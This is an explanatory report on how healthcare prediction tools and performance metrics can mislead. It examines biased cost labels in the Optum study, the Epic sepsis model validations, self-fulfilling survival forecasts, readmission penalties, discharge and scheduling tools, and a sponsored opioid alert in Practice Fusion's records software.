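The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared predicted and actual costs for each race would have found little wrong.

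But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same scores. They had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

The difference came from spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. Less of their spending went on surgery and specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including difficulty getting transport or time off work, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors perceive and treat Black patients. The algorithm could reproduce this gap without data on race, because an accurate forecast of spending includes it.

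The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how much this affected access to the programme. They repeatedly swapped a White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients above it rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The simulation used illness recorded during the year the algorithm was forecasting, which nobody could have known in advance. Its result therefore measures the size of the disparity, and a better algorithm would remove only part of it.

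### Changing only the label

The researchers then trained three new models on the same hospital's data, again without race, and changed only the label. For each model, they looked at the patients in the top 3 per cent of predicted risk.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
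| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

General predictive performance would have given little reason to choose one of these models over another, since each predicted all the outcomes reasonably well. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first row to the last. The developers could have made this change without a new statistical technique, but they would have needed data on patients' health as well as their bills.

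Doctors had the final say on many enrolments, and they corrected only a little of the disparity. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and picking those with the worst predicted health among them would have given 26.9 per cent. This is weak evidence about the doctors' judgement, because the researchers could not observe everything that affected enrolment, such as administrative hurdles, but it does show that the doctors' involvement did not solve the problem.

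After finishing the study, the team contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. News reports identified the product as Impact Pro, made by Optum. Optum replied publicly that the tool predicted cost well, as it was designed to do, which the study had also found. It added that cost was only one of several things hospitals were meant to consider.

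The replication somewhat reduces the concern that this was one algorithm at one centre. The enrolment figures still come from a single hospital, and another hospital's cut-offs or doctors might have produced different ones. Nobody tested whether the programme would have improved the health of the patients the algorithm passed over. The study assumed, as the industry does, that the sickest patients would benefit most. A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. People who seldom see a doctor will look healthier than they are under this label too.

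The researchers later offered other organisations free help removing bias from their algorithms, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a digest from the foundation that funded the study. Labels other than cost can have the same problem. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) examined four models that predict readmission within 30 days in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*. All four predict the use of hospital care rather than the need for it. A patient who gets worse at home but cannot afford to come back, or does not trust the hospital, counts as a good result. The team found no validation study that compared any of the four models' performance for Black and White patients.

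They also describe a model of stroke risk in which colon-cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury helped predict stroke. None of these is a plausible warning sign. They probably identify people who use a lot of healthcare and so have more chances to receive a diagnosis.

### More data, worse choices

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that giving a model every available input can make its predictions worse when the label is biased. Developers usually do this because they expect useful inputs to improve the predictions and the rest to do no harm. The paper's main example is policing, where a person's neighbourhood may affect the chance of arrest much more than it affects crime.

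Two patients might have the same list of recorded illnesses, though one lives next to a clinic and visits every month, while the other lives two hours away and visits once a year. The distant patient is probably sicker, since far fewer visits produced the same list. But the patient next door will probably cost more next year. If the developer adds distance from the clinic as an input, the model will predict cost more accurately but rank these two patients in the wrong order of need.

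The proof shows when an extra input does harm. Let X be the inputs the model already has, Y the patient's true need, and D the amount by which the extra input moves the patient's prediction up or down. With need and predictions on the same scale, adding the input changes the average squared error against need by

E[D²] − 2E[Cov(D, Y | X)].

The first term is the error added by moving predictions at all. The second is the reduction in error if those movements follow need among patients who are otherwise alike. If the new input raises half the predictions by one unit and lowers the other half by one unit, the first term is 1, so the average covariance must be more than 0.5 for the input to help. An input therefore increases error if it moves predictions away from need, or if its movements follow need only weakly. If the label differs from need only by independent random noise, more inputs generally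 help, which is the usual advice.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on synthetic patient data that Obermeyer's team had released, which imitates the original records. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic details, and a smaller one with 128 inputs, all about current health. They checked how many patients each model identified who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model identified more of them at every programme size, and it also selected more Black patients.

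A hospital that has only cost data to use as a label can therefore reduce the damage by leaving past spending out of the inputs. To decide what else to leave out, it needs some idea of how each input relates to true need, which it has not measured. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring need directly in a smaller group of patients, or checking whether the decision holds under a range of plausible assumptions.

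### Treatment recorded as illness

An early warning of sepsis could be very valuable. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research associating each hour of delay in treatment with a 4 per cent increase in mortality. But sepsis is also hard to label because no single test establishes who has it or when it began. Developers have to infer both from records, and much of that information is about what clinicians did, such as taking a blood culture, starting antibiotics or entering a diagnosis code for billing.

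Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of hospitals adopted. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists the first version's likely faults. It used antibiotics as an input, and its developers compared it against "nonclinical outcome labels", a description that would fit billing codes. A doctor who orders antibiotics for sepsis already suspects it, so if her order raises the score, the model will do well in a test of accuracy but give her no new information.

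In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a study of 38,455 hospital stays. At a commonly used alert threshold, the sepsis model gave no warning before onset in 67 per cent of sepsis cases. It nevertheless raised alerts for 18 per cent of all stays, and only about one flagged patient in eight had sepsis. In just 7 per cent of sepsis cases, the model flagged a patient whose doctors had not given antibiotics promptly.

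The study also reported the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 for its model, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

Epic replied that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and left out the tuning hospitals need to do before using the model. This is a fair point about the alerts, since each hospital can choose a threshold that gives fewer false alarms but misses more cases. It is a weaker response to the AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds and so does not depend on which one a hospital picks.

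Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, tested in 2024 whether the scores rose before clinicians had begun to act. The AUC was 0.62 when they used all the scores up to the moment patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47 when they excluded scores from after the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as a blood culture or a dose of antibiotics. Other hospitals had better results, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside evaluations. But the Michigan test that excluded the later scores comes closest to what a ward doctor needs to know, and the model did no better than chance on it.

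### The second version

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It learns from each hospital's own records and uses Sepsis-3, a widely accepted clinical definition, as its label. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while the original's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. With each model set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients the new one flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the original.

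This is a clear improvement, though most alerts were still false and the chosen setting misses 40 per cent of cases by design. The score needed to reach that setting ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

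The new model also did better against clinicians. Its AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. In the cases it caught, the model was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians, depending on the site. Those lead times exclude patients whose doctors noticed first.

The label still depends on what care was recorded. In the study, an infection counted as suspected only if staff took a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed would not appear as a case, so missing her would not lower the model's score.

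The comparison may also have favoured the new model because its alerts reached clinicians during the study, whereas the old model ran silently. An alert could have led a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs were failing for a reason other than sepsis. With those orders, the patient could meet the definition of sepsis, and the study would then count the alert as correct. This probably did not happen often, since sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the switch.

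### Forecasts that confirm themselves

A forecast can also come true because people act on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes models that harm a group of patients when doctors use them but still look accurate afterwards.

A hypothetical intensive-care unit has 200 patients, all of whom would normally receive an intensive treatment. A model trained on the unit's past records predicts a 40 per cent chance of survival for half of them and an 80 per cent chance for the other half. Both forecasts are correct for patients who get the treatment. The treatment is scarce, so the unit withholds it from anyone whose predicted chance is below 50 per cent. Only 10 of those 100 patients survive without it.

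| | Everyone treated as before | Treatment withheld from low scorers | Extra care for low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 100 low scorers | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Survivors among 100 high scorers | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Total deaths | 80 | 110 | 50 |
| AUC of the same forecasts | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.57 |

Thirty more people die than before, all of them patients the model had marked as likely to die, so its AUC rises from 0.71 to 0.85. The last column shows what would happen if the unit used the same forecasts to give low scorers extra care and 70 of them survived. Thirty fewer people would die than before, but the AUC would fall to 0.57. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would keep the first policy despite the extra deaths, and might well abandon the second.

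A calibration check, which compares forecast rates with actual outcomes, would show that the model predicted 40 per cent survival among the low scorers, while 10 per cent survived. But the hospital might conclude that the model was too optimistic and retrain it on the latest records. The new version would predict 10 per cent, doctors would go on withholding the treatment, and 10 per cent would survive. The forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, and nothing in the recent data would show that 30 of those 100 patients could have lived.

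Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model is useless for doctors' decisions if it is well calibrated both before and after they start using it. When doctors use a forecast to change treatment for patients with a certain score, and the change affects survival, the survival rate at that score moves away from the forecast. So if the rate stays where it was, using the model has not changed how those patients fare on average. The retrained model in the example is calibrated because the doctors were already withholding treatment when it arrived, so using it did not change outcomes.

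The unit again chose the wrong label. It predicted who would survive with treatment, when it needed to predict how much difference treatment would make. Suppose 75 of the 100 high scorers would have survived without treatment. Treating them saves 5 lives, while treating the low scorers saves 30, so if the unit could treat only half its patients, it chose the wrong half. In other cases, the patients with the worst outlook do gain least from treatment, and some would not want intensive treatment anyway. A survival forecast alone does not show which of these situations applies.

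*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a well-known example of the same mistake. A model trained on hospital records in the 1990s learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Patients with asthma had done well because hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the model to choose patients for treatment at home, they might have denied these patients the care that had kept them alive. The researchers noticed the problem before anyone used the model in this way. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) uses the term "causal blind spots" for problems with prediction models that guide treatment decisions.

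Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that harmful self-fulfilling forecasts are possible, but their proofs cannot establish how common such forecasts are. These forecasts are likely to be hardest to spot where survival depends on treatment and doctors already tend to give up early on patients with a poor outlook, because the training data will then contain few patients who did better than expected.

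### Checking for the wrong label

Comparing labels is the easiest safeguard, because developers can do it before any patient is affected. They train the same model on two or three plausible labels and check which patients move into or out of the group that gets help. If hardly anyone moves, the choice of label matters little, but if many do, as in the cost study, somebody has to decide which label best fits the programme's purpose and explain why.

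Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, offer a way to do some of this with little data. Their measure estimates how many examples a model needs in order to learn about a group of patients. They applied it to 1,024 patients, half of them Black, using the three labels from the 2019 study. With total cost as the label, the estimates for high-risk Black and White patients differed by a factor of about 1.4, which suggests that the label was selecting different kinds of patient in each group. With chronic conditions as the label, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The measure can help to find a label that treats two groups alike, but such a label can still be wrong for both, and bed-days saved might be an example.

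Audits by group have a similar weakness. An audit of the cost algorithm against its own label would have found almost no racial disparity, so the auditor must use a measure that the developers did not train on, such as laboratory results. Such a measure may still not be enough for sepsis. Wong and colleagues checked the new Epic model by age, sex, race and ethnicity, but they used the same definition of sepsis throughout. If doctors are slower to suspect sepsis in one group, the data will omit some of that group's cases, and the audit cannot count them as misses.

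To evaluate a self-fulfilling forecast, a hospital has to compare patients whose doctors see the forecast with similar patients whose doctors do not, preferably by assigning them at random. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues did this with Epic's first sepsis model in an emergency department and published the results in 2022. Among 598 patients, the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. The trial took place at one hospital, and the alerts also went to a pharmacist, who may account for some of the improvement. Still, it suggests that a model with a poor record on accuracy can help patients if the hospital responds well to its alerts, and that accuracy is only a proxy for benefit.

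In the intensive-care example, a trial with a few dozen low-scoring patients in each group would probably have exposed the harm, because the difference between 40 and 10 per cent survival is so large. Most real effects are much smaller, and detecting them can take thousands of patients. Few hospitals could run a trial that large for every tool they buy, but hospitals can at least check a model's accuracy on their own patients before using it. Wong and colleagues report that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without this check.

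## What happens when hospitals aim AI at throughput, ratings and revenue?

Hospitals use software to shorten stays, fill clinics, bill for more of their work and improve their published results. Researchers have measured patient deaths for some of these efforts, but only the targeted metric for others. The best-studied case is the American attempt to reduce readmissions, which began with a payment rule rather than an algorithm.

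### Readmissions and deaths

The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program (HRRP), which Congress created in 2010, cuts Medicare's payments to hospitals whose patients return unusually often within 30 days of discharge. It first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and the penalties started in October 2012. By late 2018 they totalled nearly $2 billion, according to a cardiologist quoted in AJMC's *HRRP May Have Done More Harm for Patients With Heart Failure*.

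A hospital can lower its readmission rate by planning discharges better and phoning patients afterwards, but also by refusing to admit people who need a bed. Like the score in the invented discharge example, the rate does not account for deaths.

Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After*, examined about 9 million Medicare hospital stays. The table gives their figures for 2006 and 2014, before any adjustment for how ill the patients were. (The rows cover slightly different groups of patients, so they do not add up exactly.)

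| | Heart attack | Heart failure | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmitted within 30 days | 18.9% to 16.0% | 23.0% to 21.4% | 17.4% to 16.5% |
| Died in hospital | 10.4% to 9.7% | 4.3% to 3.5% | 5.3% to 4.0% |
| Died within 30 days of discharge | 7.4% to 7.0% | 7.4% to 9.2% | 7.6% to 8.6% |
| Died in either period | 17.9% to 15.0% | 12.7% to 13.6% | about 13.2% in both years |

Among heart-failure patients, readmissions fell while the death rate after discharge rose by almost two percentage points. But the death rate was already rising by 2007, three years before the programme was created, so the dispute is about whether it then rose faster than it would have without the programme.

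Khera and colleagues fitted a line to monthly death rates, adjusted for patients' illnesses, and found that the trend in deaths after discharge did not steepen by a statistically significant amount after either the announcement in 2010 or the first penalties in 2012. Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, instead divided ten years into four equal periods and compared the averages. Heart-failure deaths after discharge rose by 0.27 percentage points between the two periods before the programme, then by 0.49 and 0.52 points over the next two. These later rises exceeded the first by 0.22 and 0.25 points, or roughly one extra death for every 400 to 450 patients, and both differences were statistically significant.

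For heart failure, Khera and colleagues found no clear evidence of a rise in the death rate, but they did not rule out the rise that Wadhera and colleagues reported. They estimated that the trend in the death rate steepened by 0.006 points a month after the announcement, with a confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.015. Over the 30 months before the penalties began, their estimate would add about 0.09 points to the average death rate, and the top of the interval would add about 0.22.

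For pneumonia, the studies do conflict. Wadhera and colleagues found that the death rate after discharge was 0.22 percentage points above trend following the announcement and 0.40 points above it following the penalties, whereas Khera and colleagues found that the rise slowed slightly, if it changed at all. They also measured different trends before the programme. Khera and colleagues found that the rate was already rising by 0.15 points every 30 months, compared with only 0.04 in the study by Wadhera and colleagues. The slower the earlier rise, the more of the later rise can be attributed to the programme. The teams adjusted for patients' illnesses in different ways, which may explain the discrepancy.

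The starting point of the count also matters. If a hospital sends a dying woman home two days sooner, her death moves from the second row of the table to the third, even though she dies no earlier. Wadhera and colleagues found no significant increase for any of the three conditions when they counted deaths within 45 days of admission, wherever they happened. They also found that most of the extra deaths after discharge were among patients who had not been readmitted. This could mean that hospitals turned away people who needed a bed, or that more people chose to die at home.

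The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, concluded that the programme reduced readmissions without raising mortality. Its evidence depends partly on adjusting for illness, and in 2011 Medicare increased the number of secondary diagnoses a hospital could report for each stay from 9 to 24. Patients with more recorded diagnoses look sicker, so the same number of deaths looks better after adjustment. MedPAC accepts that this explains some of the improvement but says it is hard to tell how much. It also thinks patients really were sicker, because hospitals were admitting fewer people with milder disease. MedPAC first reported that readmissions for all conditions had fallen from 16.7 to 15.0 per cent by 2016, then corrected the 2016 figure to 15.6 per cent because it had missed some late returns.

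On balance, the evidence does not establish that the programme caused any deaths, though a small increase in heart-failure deaths remains possible. Researchers lacked a good comparison group because the rule applied to almost every hospital at once. Huckfeldt, Escarce and colleagues (2019), in *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older*, found no sign that Black patients suffered most, as some people had feared. Deaths among heart-failure patients followed similar trends in both groups, and deaths after heart attacks fell more among Black patients.

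There is better evidence that the readmission rate is incomplete. It counts only patients whom a hospital readmits, and leaves out those who come back to the emergency department or stay for observation, a status that can involve a night in a hospital bed without an admission. In *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues (2025) followed 76,936 admissions in one Wisconsin network. Patients returned within 30 days after about 15 per cent of these admissions, but the official measure would have counted returns after only 11 per cent. This does not show that the hospitals diverted anyone to improve their score, though a review, *Electronic Health Record Interventions to Reduce Risk of Hospital Readmissions*, raises the possibility that observation stays account for some of the early national improvement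 in the rate.

Readmission penalties may also fall on the wrong hospitals. *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration* (Chopra, Ryan and Hoffman, 2026) estimates that correcting for unrecorded differences between patients would shift between $284 million and $297 million in penalties from some hospitals to others each year. Hospitals in areas where many people have private Medicare plans would pay less. This would make sense if healthier people tend to join those plans, leaving sicker people in the group that Medicare uses to calculate the readmission rate.

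### Predicting who can go home

Shorter stays can be good for patients. *Development and validation of a machine learning model* cites evidence that long stays increase the risk of infections, pressure ulcers and poor nutrition, and that patients do worse when they wait a long time in the emergency department for a ward bed. But length of stay does not measure how well patients manage at home or how much work falls on their families.

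The Adelaide Score, developed in South Australia, is a real tool much like the invented one in the opening case. It uses vital signs and laboratory tests to predict whether a patient will soon be discharged. For 28 days in April 2024, the Lyell McEwin Hospital gave the tool's list of likely discharges to a senior nurse and a pharmacist who worked from Thursday to Sunday. In *The Adelaide Score*, Kovoor, Stretton and colleagues compared this period with the same days a year earlier, covering 2,968 admissions in total. The median stay fell from 3.1 to 2.9 days, and readmissions within seven days fell from 7.1 to 5.0 per cent. Deaths in hospital and discharges to places other than home did not differ significantly.

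These results are encouraging, especially since readmissions fell too. But other changes in the hospital over the year may have contributed, and the median stay did not change significantly for patients discharged at weekends, when this team would be expected to make a difference. Counting only deaths in hospital also misses patients who were sent home too soon and died there. The claimed saving of about A$9.6 million a year is one month's estimate multiplied by 13, and it relies on the median stay, which can fall while total bed-days rise. Freeing a bed may help the next patient, but it saves little money if the hospital fills it the same day.

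*The Adelaide Score*, a conference abstract by Bacchi and Leslie, reports that the median stay rose from 1.7 to 2.0 days when four hospitals unexpectedly lost the score and several related digital tools. This adds some support for the score, but its effect cannot be separated from that of the other tools.

In 2019 Bradford Royal Infirmary, an 800-bed hospital in northern England, opened a command centre where up to 30 staff sit facing a wall of screens that display beds, delays and patients whose condition may be worsening. *Bradford Teaching Hospitals NHS FT Command Centre*, published by the centre's supplier, GE HealthCare, reports that the trust rose from 119th to fifth among 140 hospital trusts on the emergency care standard.

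*Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety*, an independent study by Mebrahtu, McInerney and colleagues (2023), compared Bradford with nearby hospitals that had no command centre at the start. Mortality in Bradford fell relative to its earlier trend, but it fell about as much at the other hospitals. Readmissions within 72 hours improved only in Bradford. The researchers found no significant effect on any of the safety measures when they considered the technology alone, without the wider reorganisation of patient flow that preceded it.

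The pandemic began a few months after the centre opened, and in *Implementing an artificial intelligence command centre in the NHS*, Johnson, McCrorie and colleagues (2024) judged it impossible to separate the effects of the two. Staff told them the centre had been invaluable, but some ward staff felt watched and feared unwelcome interventions from the control room. The supplier's ranking and these findings can both be right, because a hospital can rise in a league table for many reasons and the research data end in August 2021.

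Hospital wards have good reasons to hide empty beds, because declaring one brings them a new patient and more work, while most of the benefit goes to the emergency department. *Incentives, Equilibria, and the Limits of Healthcare AI* (Ercole, 2026) models this as a game. Suppose hiding a bed is worth 6 points more to a ward than declaring it. Software that speeds up discharge paperwork helps the ward either way, so the difference stays roughly the same. Software that exposes hidden beds changes the ward's choice only if the expected penalty exceeds 6 points, so with a one-in-five chance of discovery, the penalty must exceed 30. Ercole's alternative is to make declaring a bed less burdensome, for example by promising the ward an extra nurse before the new patient arrives. The model is not based on data, but it offers a plausible reason why a better forecast may not free many beds. It also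 suggests a risk that penalties will push wards to give up the spare capacity that keeps their existing patients safe.

Nobody has shown that discharge tools harm patients, and the Adelaide trial suggests a modest benefit. But the evidence is thin. *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Length of Stay for General Surgery Patients* (Blum, Glynatsis and colleagues, 2026) found only nine eligible studies among 4,115 records. Some developers have chosen a better aim. In *Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU*, Wu, Shirley and colleagues (2025) built an intensive-care model around discharges that avoid both readmission and death, though they tested it only on past records.

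### Who sits in the waiting room

When patients miss appointments, doctors sit idle and other people wait longer for an appointment. Clinics therefore book two patients into some slots, and software can pick the patients least likely to come. Samorani's *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling* explains that the usual objective is a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime. It includes patients' total waiting time, regardless of which patients wait.

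A hypothetical clinic has three 20-minute slots and four patients. Two of the patients have a 60 per cent chance of coming and two have a 90 per cent chance. If the clinic books the two less reliable patients in the same slot, it can expect about 7 minutes of waiting in total and 0.36 empty slots. If it books the two reliable patients in the same slot instead, it can expect 16 minutes and 0.81 empty slots. The first schedule has less waiting and fewer empty slots, but all the waiting falls on the less reliable pair, who each wait 6 minutes on average when they turn up.

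*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) showed how overbooking based on predicted no-shows leads to a racial disparity. If Black patients have a higher predicted risk of missing appointments, perhaps because they are more likely to lack transport or flexible working hours, the software puts more of them in the crowded slots. They then wait longer, even if the prediction is accurate and the clinic runs efficiently. Long waits might also discourage people from coming back, which would raise their predicted risk, though this is speculation.

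The researchers changed the objective to reduce the waiting time of whichever racial group would otherwise wait longest, according to INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems*. In the small example, the fairer schedule, which pairs one patient of each kind, raises total waiting from 7 to 11 minutes, but a real clinic has many more ways to arrange its day. The paper's abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Overbooked and Overlooked*, reports that the method eliminated the disparity in simulated and real data with no significant increase in cost.

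The harm here is worse service for one group, and the research does not show that anyone's health suffered. The fix is incomplete because it equalises only the average wait of racial groups. A reliable patient whose records suggest otherwise can still end up in a crowded slot. The fix also requires the clinic to use race in scheduling, which some patients and lawyers may oppose even when the purpose is to remove a disadvantage.

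### An alert that a drug company paid for

Some metrics have steered doctors towards particular treatments. With good intentions, Medicare once linked hospital payments to patients' ratings of how well staff had managed their pain. It stopped because of concern that this encouraged doctors to prescribe too many opioids (Venkatesh, Raza and colleagues, 2022, *Leveraging reimbursement strategies to guide value-based adoption and utilization of medical AI*).

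Practice Fusion, a Californian company that supplied electronic records to doctors' offices, asked drug companies to sponsor alerts in its software. An opioid manufacturer paid it nearly $1 million for an alert about pain, which the manufacturer's marketing staff helped to design. The alert prompted doctors to record a patient's pain, then listed possible treatments, including opioids. Bloomberg reported that it appeared about 230 million times between 2016 and the spring of 2019.

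In January 2020 the US Department of Justice announced that Practice Fusion would pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil cases. In the criminal case, the company admitted that it had sought and taken kickbacks in return for using its software to influence opioid prescribing, and it agreed to pay more than $26 million. The remaining $118.6 million or so settled civil allegations, some of which concerned other drug companies and false claims about what the software could do. The opioid kickbacks came from Purdue Pharma, which pleaded guilty later that year to charges that included its payments to Practice Fusion.

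The alert followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so it is not an example of AI failing. It is relevant because doctors could not tell from the screen that a marketing department had helped choose its objective. A sponsor could similarly influence a language model that summarises records or suggests treatments, and a change in the model's emphasis would be harder to detect than a rule. The admitted facts show that the process was corrupt and, given the dangers of opioids, that it probably harmed patients, but nobody has published a count of people who became addicted or died because of the alert.

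### Notes that bill for more

Many doctors now use AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the note. American doctors bill an office visit at one of several levels, depending on how complex their decisions were or how long they spent, and the note is their evidence for the level they bill. A tool that writes fuller notes can therefore raise a practice's income even if the doctor does nothing differently.

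A doctor might renew a prescription for high blood pressure and review the patient's stable diabetes in the same visit. If his hurried note mentions only the blood pressure, the visit would usually qualify for the third of the five billing levels. If the note includes both conditions, the visit would usually qualify for the fourth. Defenders of the technology say that its proper use is to record work that doctors did but previously failed to document. That is a good argument if the doctor reviewed the diabetes, but not if the patient merely mentioned it and the software recorded it as a problem he had managed.

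To tell whether an increase in billing comes from better records or inflated ones, an auditor would have to compare recordings of visits with the notes and check whether the doctor dealt with each condition that supported the charge. LSE's *Health systems are pouring billions into AI* (2026), which introduces a white paper by the World Economic Forum and a unit at LSE Health, lists extra billing codes among the best-demonstrated results of healthcare AI, together with time saved on documentation and additional appointments. It reports that effects on patients' health remain largely unmeasured. The time saved benefits doctors, and it may also benefit patients if doctors spend it on them.

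Fuller notes can also improve a hospital's adjusted results, as the extra diagnosis fields did in 2011. A hospital that installs a note-writing tool during a quality programme could easily mistake better documentation for better care.

### Deaths that happen somewhere else

A hospital can also improve its mortality rating by transferring dying patients to hospice care, so that their deaths don't count as in-hospital deaths. If 30 of its 1,000 patients die before discharge, its in-hospital mortality is 3 per cent. If it transfers ten of those 30 to hospice care before they die, the rate falls to 2 per cent. A transferred patient may stay in the same bed while the hospital discharges her on paper and the hospice admits her. The transfer also shortens her recorded length of stay.

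In 2023 NBC News reported allegations by doctors and nurses that HCA Healthcare, the largest for-profit hospital chain in the United States, had pressed staff to move patients into hospice care, which would improve its figures. HCA rejected the accusation and said doctors make these decisions with patients and their families. The allegations were mainly about pressure from managers. Software can help identify patients near the end of life, but the reporting does not establish that an algorithm decided any transfer.

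Even if the allegations are true, the figures alone would not show that patients were harmed. Hospice care is often what a dying person wants, and hospitals tend to offer it too late. Patients would be harmed if their families were pressed to give up treatment that the patients wanted and might have benefited from. To find out whether this happened, someone would have to review individual cases, including what doctors told the family and whether the patient was dying.

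### Pairing one metric with another

The usual remedy is to track a second measure that should get worse if people are gaming the first. Khera and colleagues describe mortality as such a "balancing measure" for readmissions. *Association of Pathways to Success Launch With Quality in Beneficiaries* applies the idea to groups of doctors and hospitals that share savings with Medicare. Their contracts reward fewer admissions for heart failure, so the researchers also tracked emergency visits for heart failure that did not lead to admission, which the contracts don't count. They expected admissions to fall and these visits to rise.

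In 2019 MedPAC recommended replacing Medicare's separate hospital quality payment schemes with a single one. The version it modelled covers readmissions, mortality, spending, patients' experience, and infections or injuries acquired in hospital. Under it, a hospital would earn no more for reducing readmissions than for reducing deaths or improving patients' experience, so it would be less tempted to reduce readmissions regardless of the effect on other outcomes.

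When a hospital pairs two measures, the second must detect the harm that improving the first could cause. Readmissions are a poor check on length of stay because they miss deaths at home. Deaths within 30 days of admission, wherever they occur, are a better check. They are also a good check on in-hospital mortality, because transferring a patient to hospice does not remove the death from the 30-day count. Two measures that depend on the same diagnosis codes can both improve when only the coding has changed, so at least one should come from another source, such as death registers or patient interviews.

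Deaths are also too rare for a single hospital to detect a rise quickly. To have a good chance of detecting an increase from 2.0 to 2.5 per cent, a hospital would need roughly 14,000 patients in each group. The Adelaide trial had about 1,500 in each, so it could easily have missed an increase of that size even if it had tracked patients after discharge. Several hospitals could pool their results, or one could collect data for most of a year. To find problems sooner, a nurse could phone a random sample of patients two days after discharge and ask whether they can get to the bathroom, whether they have their medicines and who is looking after them.

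## What happens when AI helps decide which care gets paid for?

A hospital needs a doctor to sign a patient's discharge, but an insurer can end a stay by refusing to keep paying for it. Suppose the 81-year-old woman with pneumonia goes from the ward to a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation for people who no longer need a hospital. Her insurer can require prior authorisation before she moves. During her stay, it can also use continued-stay review to check whether she still needs that level of care, and stop paying if it decides she doesn't.

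Neither decision forbids the care, but few people can pay for a nursing facility themselves for long, so most patients leave when the payment stops.

### Why a payer should refuse some care

Some treatments don't work. In a trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2002, Bruce Moseley and colleagues randomly assigned 180 people with knee arthritis to keyhole surgery or a sham operation. Over two years, the patients who had the real surgery reported no less pain than those who had the sham operation. A payer that covers such an operation exposes patients to the risks of surgery and spends money that could have bought something useful.

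Doctors who earn a fee for each procedure also have a reason to do too many. Skin substitutes, expensive coverings for wounds that won't heal, are a possible example. According to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, Medicare spends $143 per person on them in Ohio and $674 in Oklahoma. The gap reflects both prices and how often doctors use the coverings, and differences in how severe patients' wounds are seem unlikely to explain it. National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) gives an estimate of $5.8 billion for Medicare's spending on low-value services in 2022.

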